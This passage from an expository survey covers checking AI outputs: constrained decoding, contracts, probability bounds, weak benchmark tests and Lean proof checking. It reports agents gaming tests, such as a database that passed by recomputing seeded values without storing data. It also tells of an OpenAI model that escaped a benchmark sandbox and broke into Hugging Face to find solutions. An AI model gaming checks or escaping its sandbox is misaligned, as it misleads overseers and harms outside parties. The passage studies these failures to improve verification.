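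All these methods aim to reproduce the model's own distribution over valid texts. If the most probable of these texts are wrong, a perfect correction will produce wrong texts more often, which may be why ASAp helped on some tasks and not on others. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model to write well under a given grammar, which raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over greedy constrained decoding.

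### Whether format constraints harm reasoning

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reason worse when they have to answer in a format such as JSON. GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 76% in plain text to 49% when the prompt asked for JSON with a particular schema, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 87% to 23%.

Neither drop involved constrained decoding, since the format was only an instruction in the prompt. About 60% of Claude's JSON answers on these problems had parsing errors, which constrained decoding would have prevented. GPT-3.5 had almost no parsing errors, so they don't explain its drop. On a different task, where Tam and colleagues used OpenAI's JSON mode, all of GPT-3.5's responses put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. When they tested GPT-4o mini on school mathematics, it scored 92%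 with a strictly enforced schema, 95% in plain text and 87% with format instructions alone. On classification tasks, JSON mode often helped.

Will Kurt of dottxt, which makes constrained-decoding software, blamed the losses on poor prompts and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues followed his setup, which puts the reasoning field before the answer. The best engine raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 3 to 4 points on each of three reasoning tasks.

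*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of the prompt from that of the decoder. In six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Most of the newer commercial models lost no accuracy, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better with enforced JSON. GPT-5.4 nano also did well with enforced JSON on mathematics, but its accuracy fell by 59 points with enforced XML.

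*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) found the opposite pattern for a model with 1 billion parameters. Its accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 24.6% to 20.6% when the prompt asked for a format, and to 6.0% when the decoder enforced it. The accuracy lost to enforcement therefore varies widely between models and setups. The remedy in both studies was to let the model reason freely first and then put the result into the required format.

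Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking can't lower accuracy under certain conditions. Let Zₜ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t on the way to the correct answer. Masking divides by Zₜ at each step, so

P(correct answer with masking) = P(correct answer without it) / (Z₁ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is at most 1, so the probability can only stay the same or rise. In one of their experiments, six models first reasoned freely and then gave a short answer. Constraining that answer raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points.

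The proof holds only if the prompt and the reasoning are the same in both cases and the constraint allows the correct answer. In the proof, a correct answer in the wrong format counts as a failure, whereas Lee and colleagues tried to recover such answers. Much of masking's gain under the stricter rule comes from answers that a person would have accepted despite their format.

The theorem is compatible with the distortion Park and colleagues found. In the example with tokens A and B, suppose the right outputs are exactly the valid texts that start with B.

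| Method | Chance of a right output |
|---|---|
| One unconstrained attempt | 9% |
| Token masking | 10% |
| Unconstrained attempts until one is valid | 91% |

Masking does slightly better than a single unconstrained attempt, as the theorem implies, but far worse than retrying. The theorem is not a reason to prefer masking when a few retries are possible.

### Contracts: conditions on meaning

A validator can check more than form. In ordinary software, a contract sets conditions that must hold before a piece of code runs (preconditions) and after it runs (postconditions). *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) applies this idea to language model calls. For the refund tool, a precondition could be that the customer has logged in, and a postcondition that the account belongs to that customer. A program that looks up 48213707 in the company's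 database would then reject the call, even though it satisfies the schema.

The contract layer checks the types of the input and then the preconditions. The model generates an output, and the layer checks the output's type and the postconditions. After a failure, the model gets the error messages from all its attempts so far and tries again, up to a set limit. Success isn't guaranteed, so Leoveanu-Condrei measures the share of runs in which every condition holds.

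If the attempts run out, the layer can return either a safe default or the model's unchecked output, so that a failed contract never stops the system. That may be acceptable for a summary, but a refund tool should not issue the payment in this case, so the developer has to choose a default that blocks it.

A contract also misses any error that its conditions don't cover. If the customer has two accounts and the model picks the wrong one, the postcondition above still holds. Conditions that are too strict reject good outputs, and some conditions, such as "the explanation is clear", need a model to judge them, which can make mistakes.

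### Guaranteed bounds on a model's behavior

Constraints and contracts act on one output at a time. Before releasing a model, a developer may also want to know how likely it is to break a rule. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a program of the same name that calculates guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt satisfies a condition. The condition can be any deterministic program that reads a complete response and returns yes or no.

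BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses, starting from the empty text, which has a probability of 1. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick the most probable text that is still unresolved.
2. If that text is incomplete, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and replace the text with all its one-token extensions.
3. If it is complete, check whether it satisfies the condition.
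4. Update the bounds. The lower bound is the total probability of the complete responses that passed, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that failed.

If the passing responses found so far have a total probability of 0.55 and the failing ones 0.25, the true probability of passing lies between 0.55 and 0.75. These bounds are correct whenever BEAVER stops. It normally stops when no incomplete text has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when it has used up its budget of model runs. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that extends one text per model run can reach the same tolerance in fewer runs. A text is never more probable than its beginning, so every such method has to extend each incomplete text above the tolerance, and BEAVER extends no others.

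They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three tasks, and added instructions designed to provoke bad behavior. They called a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable response was below 0.9. For Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER proved that 281 of the 300 prompts in a test of toxic language were risky. A sampling method proved this for only 52, although it used more model runs. BEAVER's advantage was small on insecure code, where it left 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts undecided, depending on the model.

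The sampling method in this comparison has an unusually demanding task. It also has to produce bounds that are certain, so it counts only the exact probabilities of the responses it has drawn. Ordinary statistics would settle clear cases quickly. For example, if 14 of 20 sampled responses are toxic, the chance of a toxic response is almost certainly above 10%. Very rare violations are harder for both approaches. In the toxicity test, BEAVER left 21% to 39% of the probability unresolved on average, so it couldn't have shown that violations occur less than once in a thousand responses.

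BEAVER needs the model's full next-token probabilities, which outsiders usually can't get for commercial models. Its bounds apply to one prompt at temperature 1. They also depend on the checking program, so if a toxicity classifier misclassifies a response, the bounds include that error.

The tightest limit is on response length. Wadhwa and colleagues capped responses at 16 tokens in a test for leaked email addresses and at 32 in the other two, where a prompt took about two minutes. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a text's probability falls below their tolerance of 0.001 after 66 tokens. In a response of several hundred tokens, nearly all the probability would stay unresolved.

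## What passing tests shows

Many of the longer outputs agents produce are programs, which can also be checked by running them. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. Passing shows that the program works for that input, but its users need it to work for every input they give it.

Sometimes a tester can try every input. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible inputs. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

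### How much a sample can show

Suppose a program gives wrong results on a fraction f of all inputs, and a tester draws n inputs at random. Each test passes with probability 1 − f, so

P(all n tests pass) = (1 − f)ⁿ

The chance that a faulty program passes every test is calculated the same way as the chance that an agent completes a run without mistakes. A program that fails on 1% of inputs passes 100 random tests 37% of the time, and it takes 299 tests to bring that chance below 5%. As a rule of thumb, if a program fails on a fraction f of inputs, 3/f random tests give a 95% chance of at least one failure.

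Finding a rare bug takes a very large number of tests. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had agents write key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. One version sometimes returned a value that another process had only half overwritten, about once in 225 million reads. A test with a million random reads would miss that bug 99.6% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would require about 675 million reads.

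The formula assumes that the tester draws from the same inputs as the users. This invented function, which takes a year that a user has typed and reports whether it is a leap year, shows what happens otherwise:

```
def is_leap(text):
    return int(text) % 4 == 0
```

The function treats every multiple of 4 as a leap year. But years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400, so the function is right about 2000 and wrong about 1900 and 2100. It fails on three years in every 400, which makes f 0.0075. If a tester draws 100 years at random, with replacement, from a 400-year cycle, all the tests will pass 47% of the time. Tests drawn only from 1901 to 2099 will never reveal the error, but a tester who knows the calendar can find it with a single test of the year 1900.

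The fraction f therefore depends on the inputs as well as the program. A hotel's booking system could use this function safely for decades, unlike an archive of old letters. Real bugs also tend to occur with special inputs that random draws rarely include, such as empty fields, very large numbers and the last day of a month.

### Four kinds of test

A unit test checks one small part of a program on an input someone picked. Someone might test `is_leap` with 2023, 2024 and 2000, and it would pass all three. Unit tests catch the mistakes that their author thought of. An author who believes that every fourth year is a leap year might even add a test that requires 1900 to count as one, which would reject the correct function.

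In property-based testing, the tester writes a rule that must hold for all inputs, and software generates the inputs. For example, any 400 consecutive years must contain exactly 97 leap years. `is_leap` returns true for 100 of them, so it fails whichever starting year the software picks. But the test catches the bug only if the bug breaks the chosen rule. It is also true that no two consecutive years are both leap years, and `is_leap` passes a test of that rule.

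Fuzzing runs a program on large amounts of random or malformed input to find crashes. It would soon reveal that `is_leap` crashes on an empty field or on "20x4". It would not reveal the wrong answer for 1900, because the function returns that answer without crashing.

Mutation testing checks how well tests detect mistakes. Software makes small changes to a program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs the tests on each changed version, or mutant. If the tests still pass, they can't detect that mistake. For example, removing the rule about centuries from a correct leap-year function produces `is_leap`, which passes the three unit tests above, so the tester learns that a test like 1900 is missing. Mutation testing is less helpful when it starts from the faulty `is_leap`. Changing the 4 to a 2 also produces a mutant that passes, which shows that a test like 2022 is missing but doesn't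 reveal the bug.

Engineers also measure coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. `is_leap` has only one line in its body, so a single test gives full coverage and still misses both bugs.

### Wrong programs that pass

Most benchmarks for AI-written code rely on unit tests, many of which have turned out to be weak. In 2023, the EvalPlus project showed this for two popular sets of short programming problems by adding 80 times as many tests, according to *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026).

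Later audits mostly concern SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from real bug reports and requests in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets a report or request and the code, but not the tests. Its change, called a patch, counts as correct if it passes two groups of tests from the project: those that failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it, and those that passed both before and after. The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix rather than every possible fix.

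Yu and colleagues describe a request to change how the web framework Django passes a password to a database program. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. The developers' test used only the password "secret", which is already text. As a result, 25 patches without the conversion passed the test, although they fail if the password is a number.

To find more such cases, Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 screened tasks, in four steps:

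1. A language model wrote additional tests, using the request and the developers' fix.
2. It loosened tests that depended on details of that particular fix.
3. Software found lines related to the change that no test had executed, and the model wrote tests for them.
4. The model wrote plausible but wrong patches. Whenever one passed all the tests so far, the model added a test to reject it.

They then retested 11,041 patches from the 30 best agents on the public ranking. All of these patches had passed the original tests, but the new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The first two steps exposed at least one wrong patch on 190 of the 500 tasks, the coverage step raised this to 198, and the mutants raised it to 251. Writing tests to execute more lines therefore helped much less than writing tests to catch specific mistakes. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35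 were incomplete fixes.

The 30 agents made 15,000 attempts, of which 3,959 failed the original tests. If all 3,959 were wrong, then 2,184 of the 6,143 wrong patches, or 36%, passed those tests. At that rate, passing multiplies the odds that a patch is right by less than three.

Some of the new tests were also flawed. On 53 tasks, they required patches to match details of the developers' fix, and Yu and colleagues corrected them by hand. Leaving those tasks out lowers the share of rejected patches to about 15%. The Django example is also debatable, since the request was only to reorganize the code and a numeric password is an unusual input.

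Other audits used different methods and got very different figures:

- *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual study of 251 patches by an early GPT-4 agent, of which 12.75% passed the tests but were wrong.
- *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined three systems. On average, 7.8% of their accepted patches failed when the researchers ran all of the developers' tests. Patches that passed all of them could still be wrong, often because they also changed something else.
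- *UTBoost* (2025) added tests written by a language model and corrected the software that reads the test results. It found 169 wrongly accepted patches in SWE-bench Verified and 176 in SWE-bench Lite, another subset.
- *SWE-Proof* (2026) searched for inputs on which patches by Claude Opus 4.8 behaved differently from the developers' fixes. The model's score fell from 85.0% to 58.2% when such patches counted as failures, so almost a third of its accepted patches differed somewhere.

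A difference in behavior is not always an error, because a request may leave some behavior open. The last figure therefore probably overestimates how many patches are wrong. The low figures come from less thorough searches. The *UTBoost* tests rejected only 105 (about 1%) of the 11,041 patches that Yu and colleagues examined.

Human reviewers don't fully agree with such audits either. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used language models to identify wrong patches that had passed the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents. Two of the researchers then judged 15 of these patches without seeing the models' verdicts. One researcher judged 10 of them wrong, and the other judged 12 wrong.

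Stronger tests also changed the rankings. With the *UTBoost* corrections, 11 of 45 positions changed on SWE-bench Verified and 18 of 44 on SWE-bench Lite. With the tests by Yu and colleagues, all 30 agents changed position, and the leader fell to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. Many of these agents had started with nearly equal scores. The leader had been 1.4 points ahead of the second agent, less than the difference between the best and worst of ten runs of a single agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues. However, variation between runs is much too small to explain the average drop of 14.6 points.

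### Where SWE-bench Verified stands

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 with the help of software engineers and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons other than the false accepts described above.

Tests can reject correct patches. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for things the request had never mentioned. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the request, so a correct patch with a different function name failed.

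These 138 tasks were selected for being hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the flawed tasks number 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.0%, so it passed at least seven tasks that OpenAI considers flawed.

OpenAI's other reason, contamination, may explain such successes. The projects and their fixes are public, so they end up in training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce some of the developers' fixes or the exact wording of some requests. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, it recalled a parameter from Django's release notes that the tests required but the request did not clearly ask for.

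A high score on SWE-bench Verified still shows that an agent can fix many real bugs, but small differences between leading models' scores are weak evidence of a difference in ability. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found less contamination. SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks but no stronger tests. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 of its tasks, the agents' scores fell by 16.5 points on average.

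### Programs fitted to their tests

The formula (1 − f)ⁿ also assumes that nobody chose the program because it passed. Suppose an agent writes 500 programs, each wrong on a different 5% of inputs, and runs all of them on the same 100 random tests. Each program has a 0.6% chance of passing every test, but the chance that at least one does is 95%. If the agent submits a program that passed, its perfect score is very weak evidence that it is correct. A fresh set of 100 random tests would reveal an error 99.4% of the time.

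An agent that sees its results after every attempt can also adapt to them. The best-known recent example is a database that an agent made about six times faster. The database passed its tests, but the agent "had stopped storing data", as Lorica wrote in *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (November 2026), retelling the example from a conference talk by the computer scientist Ion Stoica.

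Liu, Stoica and colleagues report that their system for writing key-value stores had gone about 12 rounds without progress when the speed suddenly jumped. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that handles reads. The benchmark computed each value from its key and a small seed, and the agent had noticed the pattern. Its program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value whenever the benchmark requested it. The recomputed values matched, so the program passed the correctness checks.

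The shortcut saved memory. In the study's standard setting, 250 million 100-byte values take up 25 gigabytes, while the same number of seeds takes up 4 gigabytes. A store that fits in memory doesn't have to wait for the disk. But real data, such as a customer's address, can't be recomputed from a seed, so the program would have been useless as a database.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, a later paper from the same group, distinguish three ways in which an accepted program can fail:

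- An evaluation gap means that the checks miss a violation of a stated requirement under the conditions they are supposed to cover. `is_leap` passing its unit tests is an example.
- A requirement gap means that the stated requirements differ from what people want.
- A model gap means that the assumed conditions differ from those in real use. "Model" here means a description of the environment, not a language model.

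A proof that a program meets its requirements can close the first gap but not the other two. Krentsel and colleagues attribute the database case to both of those, because nobody had written that the store must keep arbitrary values and because the test values were predictable. The predictability seems more important, since an example specification in the earlier paper already requires a read to return the last value written, and the agent's program would break that rule for almost any value outside the benchmark.

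Better test data wouldn't have helped in another of their cases. An optimizer was supposed to spread work evenly over the parts of an AI model known as experts, but it improved its score by sending some of them no work, because the objective didn't require it to use every expert.

Even a correct program may be fast only because it was tailored to the benchmark. *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (Database Architects blog, 2026) examines GenDB-V, a formally verified database system written by agents, with reported speed-ups of 22 to 61 times over two established systems. On the blog's test machine, one of those systems takes about 540 milliseconds to run the benchmark's queries, and reading the data from memory alone takes about 280, so ordinary query processing could not be 22 times faster. Most of the gain came from structures that the agents had prepared for each query in advance. In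 a mode without them, the gain was about threefold, but one query used the fact that the benchmark's data generator always puts customer number k in row k − 1. The code checks such assumptions before relying on them, so its answers can be correct on other data, but the speed-up won't carry over.

### Hidden and independent tests

An agent can't tailor a program to inputs it has never seen. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of a hidden test in another run, where the keys were whole numbers with few gaps. The agent used each key directly as a position in a list, which is fast but fails when keys are names or widely scattered numbers. An auditor, a separate agent that reads the code and writes new tests, reran the checks with the keys scrambled in a way the first agent couldn't see. The shortcut failed, and the agent had to write a proper lookup method, which reduced the speed by 17%.

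Whether this rejection was fair depends on the intended use. If a company's keys really are consecutive numbers, the shortcut is a sensible design, and Liu and colleagues recommend stating in the specification that the keys are consecutive instead of scrambling them.

An agent may overfit less to a public test if it knows that a hidden one exists. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, danluu describes an agent that spent a month speeding up a text search program, with access to a public benchmark. The program was heavily fitted to that benchmark until the agent learned of a second, hidden one. The agent then generalized its improvements enough for the program to perform acceptably on the hidden benchmark. This is a single case without a comparison run, so learning of the hidden benchmark may not have been the only cause.

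Hiding tests from agents doesn't make the tests thorough. SWE-bench hides its tests, and they still accept many wrong patches. Tests by someone other than the program's author can catch mistakes that the author would repeat, but their value depends on how thoroughly that person tests the program. For the same 500 tasks, the independent tests in *UTBoost* exposed wrong patches on 10 tasks, while those by Yu and colleagues exposed wrong patches on 251.

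Weak tests do more damage in training, where an agent rewarded for a wrong patch may learn to write more patches like it. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* therefore turned inputs that exposed wrong patches into new tests. It kept a test only if the developers' fix and every patch not labelled wrong still passed, which left 493 new tests on 143 tasks. This rule makes the new tests less likely to reject correct patches, but it also discards good tests that catch a wrong patch the labelling missed.

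Hidden tests also have to stay out of the agent's reach. Krentsel and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from the isolated environment of a cybersecurity benchmark. It broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the benchmark's solutions.

Some failures escape even a growing set of tests. Liu and colleagues found that none of their finished databases freed the space taken up by old data, although all had passed the original tests and those the auditor had added. The benchmark ran for only 30 seconds, which was too short for the space to run out. A longer test would reveal this, but another database silently lost new data when a search for a free slot took more than 64 steps, which, according to a comment in the code, "should be extremely rare". Liu and colleagues expect that where speed depends on skipping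 such a rare case, more testing may not be enough and some form of formal verification will probably be necessary.

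## What a proof checker guarantees

A proof can cover every input to a program, including cases too rare for any test to reach. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI system proposes a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows the kernel's rules. If the kernel is sound, an unreliable proposer can waste time but can't get an invalid proof accepted.

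### From statement to proof term to kernel check

The rain example takes two lines in Lean:

```
theorem wet_road (Rain Wet : Prop) (h : Rain → Wet) (r : Rain) : Wet :=
  h r
```

The first line is the statement. `Rain` and `Wet` stand for any two propositions, `h` is a proof of "if it rains, the road is wet", and `r` is a proof that it rains. The conclusion, `Wet`, comes after the last colon. The second line is the proof.

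Lean treats a proposition as a type and a proof of it as an object of that type. A proof of "if Rain, then Wet" is a function that turns any proof of `Rain` into a proof of `Wet`. If `h` is such a function and `r` is a proof of `Rain`, then applying `h` to `r`, written `h r`, gives a proof of `Wet`, which is modus ponens.

A part of Lean called the elaborator translates the source text into a proof term, which spells out every detail:

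```
fun (Rain Wet : Prop) (h : Rain → Wet) (r : Rain) => h r
```

The kernel then works out the type of this term.

1. `h` has the type `Rain → Wet`, so it can only take a proof of `Rain`.
2. `r` has the type `Rain`, so `h r` is allowed and has the type `Wet`.
3. The whole term therefore turns proofs of the two premises into a proof of `Wet`, for any two propositions.
4. This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the theorem.

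Suppose someone has a proof `w` that the road is wet and offers `h w` as a proof that it is raining. The kernel rejects this, because `h` needs a proof of `Rain` and `w` is a proof of `Wet`. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same mistake in one of its ProofGrid proofs.

People rarely write proof terms by hand and instead use tactics, which are programs that build the terms. If the theorem's second line were `by grind`, a tactic called grind would search for the proof. Slides from Lean (2026) compare grind to a whiteboard on which a program writes facts and merges equivalent terms. Tactics are large programs and contain bugs, but the kernel checks the terms they build. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists a bug that could make grind mistake two forms of the same number for different values, and that once led it to build a proof that the kernel rejected.

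### What users still have to trust

The guarantee assumes that the rules of Lean's logic are consistent and that the kernel's code applies them correctly. It also depends on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Three are standard. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` makes objects equal when a definition groups them as equivalent, and `Classical.choice` picks an object from any type that has one. But any author can add more. The line `axiom oops : False` declares a contradiction to be true, which makes every statement provable.

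The kernel is also a program, so it relies on a compiler, a runtime (the code that manages memory, text and numbers while a program runs) and hardware. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a data-compression program with a Lean proof of correctness. The fuzzing exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proof did not cover.

A runtime bug can also make a false theorem look proved. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean's editor marking a nonsensical proof of a few lines as correct. The short proof exploited a bug in a runtime function that cuts pieces out of text, not a flaw in the kernel's rules. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

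Some proofs rely on the compiler more directly. When a proof includes a long calculation, the kernel can do it slowly by its own rules, or compiled code can do it quickly. If the proof uses compiled code, any difference between that code's result and the kernel's can make a false statement provable. In Lean versions up to 4.28, proofs that use compiled code this way show an extra axiom called `Lean.trustCompiler`, and external checkers can't check them because they have no access to the compiler.

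### Four levels of checking

*Validating a Lean Proof*, the official Lean Language Reference's guide to these risks, distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This is a sensible precaution regardless of intent, because building Lean code can run arbitrary programs.

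The guide describes four checks, each stricter than the one before.

| Check | Problems it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | a faulty or unfinished proof of this theorem | an unfinished proof of an earlier theorem that this one uses |
| `#print axioms` | unfinished proofs anywhere, and added axioms | code that stores a theorem without sending it to the kernel |
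| lean4checker | theorems that bypassed the kernel | forged proof files, and code that changes the meaning of the statement or takes over the computer |
| comparator | a changed statement, and malicious code in the proof | bugs in the kernel, the sandbox or comparator, and a wrong statement in the user's own file |

The gap in the first check comes from `sorry`, a placeholder that lets authors postpone a proof. If a theorem has `sorry` as its proof, another theorem that uses it still gets its check marks. Listing the axioms reveals the problem, because Lean turns every `sorry` into an axiom called `sorryAx`. The third check reads the finished proofs from the files where Lean stored them and runs them all through the kernel again.

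To use comparator, the user writes the theorem's statement in a separate file, called the challenge, and lists the permitted axioms. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment that malicious code should be unable to leave, and exports it as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it compares the proved statement with the challenge and passes the proof to the kernel. The sample settings on Reservoir, Lean's package index, permit only the three standard axioms and leave an optional second checker, nanoda, switched off.

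Someone has to run these checks, and large proofs require powerful hardware. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, describes how its author put Anthropic's Fermat proof in a sandbox, in case the code deleted files, and soon ran out of memory. Compiling the proof took a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The post also warns that about 45% of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, but nobody had yet done the necessary checks for many of them.

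### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026, a false theorem passed even the strictest of these checks. The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1.

Lean's developers had already fixed one kernel bug that month, on July 22. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, an attacker could exploit the bug only by running code in the same process as the kernel, so people who used comparator were safe.

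On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's chief architect (de Moura, 2026), explains how this happened.

The kernel bug concerned definitions in which a new data type appears inside another one, such as a tree that keeps its branches in a list. In some of these definitions, the kernel failed to check one part. Lean's elaborator does check that part, but the disproof's code bypassed the elaborator and sent the definition to the kernel.

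Nanoda had no such gap, but it lacked an unrelated check. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and a fix had come out a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. The disproof combined the two bugs by taking an expression that the old version of nanoda accepted and putting it where Lean's kernel didn't check.

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same trick could have "proved" the Collatz conjecture too. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after the report and released it the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* confirms that the bug also worked against comparator, and urges anyone who must guard against malicious proofs to update both Lean and nanoda.

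It is unclear why the two bugs were found so close together. Kumar believes it was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested instead that AI models had just become good enough to find such bugs. Nobody was misled for long. According to a comment in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Kumar used the disproof to help launch his company, whose product relies on a rival, verified checker, and any reviewer who read the proof, including Claude, could tell that it was a cheat.

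### The bug hunt

After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel for more programming mistakes with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. They found several and fixed them all. The release notes for version 4.33.0, published on August 10, list five definite soundness bugs, including the Collatz bug and the one from July 22. Of these, the Collatz bug and one other could affect people who used comparator without an external checker. Nanoda would have caught every mistake that the OpenAI search found.

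The search continued, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* reports three soundness problems found in adversarial testing with AI. People had found very few soundness bugs in Lean for years, and the means of finding them suddenly improved in 2026, so a run of bugs like this doesn't mean that the kernel was getting worse. But the bugs were already there, so the earlier lack of reports was weaker evidence of soundness than it seemed.

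### Paulson's objection and the reply

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks the episode exposed a flaw in Lean's design. In his July 30 blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that there is no need to store proof objects, the complete records of proofs that Lean calls proof terms.

The computer scientist Robin Milner developed the alternative in the 1970s. It makes "theorem" a protected type in a programming language, so that only the functions for the inference rules can create a theorem. In the rain example, a modus ponens function would take the theorems "if it rains, the road is wet" and "it rains" and return the theorem "the road is wet". Any program can call these functions, and because theorems can't be created any other way, the system doesn't have to store the steps that led to them.

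Supporters of proof objects say that an independent program can recheck them. Paulson replies that he knows of no case where such a program caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares proof objects to "a spare car on a trailer" that you pull everywhere in case of a breakdown. In this case, the independent checker nanoda also missed the error.

He also objects to the size of kernels like Lean's, which have built-in rules for complicated data types. Isabelle constructs such types from a few basic principles, outside its kernel, so a mistake in the construction can't lead to a contradiction. This takes much more work, but he argues it is safer.

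De Moura published a postmortem two days later that addresses several of these points without naming Paulson. Fooling both checkers took a different bug in each, and one of those bugs had already been fixed. De Moura also argues that a kernel can't rely on the rest of the system to filter out bad proofs, since an attacker can write proof files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel has to reject bad proofs in its own process, and proof terms make this separation possible.

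The later bug hunt supports de Moura's view of independent checkers. The checker nanoda caught every mistake that OpenAI's system found in Lean's kernel. People found these errors by searching for them rather than in a published theorem, so they aren't quite the cases Paulson asked for, but they show that a second checker can work. The second checker does have to be independent, because another one, lean4lean, shared the Collatz bug when its treatment of data types was copied from the official kernel.

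Paulson's criticism of the kernel's size is stronger, since the Collatz bug was in the kind of built-in rule he objects to. He wasn't sure why systems like Lean can't derive such rules from simpler ones. In August, Breitner released a tool that does much of this. It can construct any data type Lean allows from five basic ones, with proofs that the constructed type follows the expected rules.

### Kernels that come with a proof

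A more direct way to rule out bugs in a kernel is to prove its code correct. Lean 4.35, released in October 2026, came with two kernels, con-leche and con-ron, that have such proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes what the proofs establish.

The proof about con-leche interprets Lean's types as sets. Each object of a type becomes a member of the corresponding set, and `False` becomes the empty set. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts fits this interpretation. A proof of `False` would have to be a member of the empty set, so con-leche can't accept one.

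*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes an earlier attempt, begun on July 30, when Breitner asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. After a few weeks it could handle a sizable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, but constructing the justifications made it too slow. Breitner then switched to a proof about the checker itself, which has to be done only once. Claude wrote both the new checker, con-leche, and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The finished kernel checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in around 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

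The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- The set theory used in the interpretation is consistent. By a famous theorem of Kurt Gödel, Lean can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so a proof of this kind needs some outside assumption.
- The proof about con-leche is itself valid. Lean's official kernel checked it, so a bug there could in principle have let a mistake through.
- The compiler and runtime carry out con-leche's code correctly.

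Con-ron reduces the risk from the third assumption. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a language with its own compiler and runtime, and then proved that the Rust version follows the same checking algorithm. If a bug in Lean's runtime made con-leche accept a false proof, Rust would be very unlikely to have the same bug.

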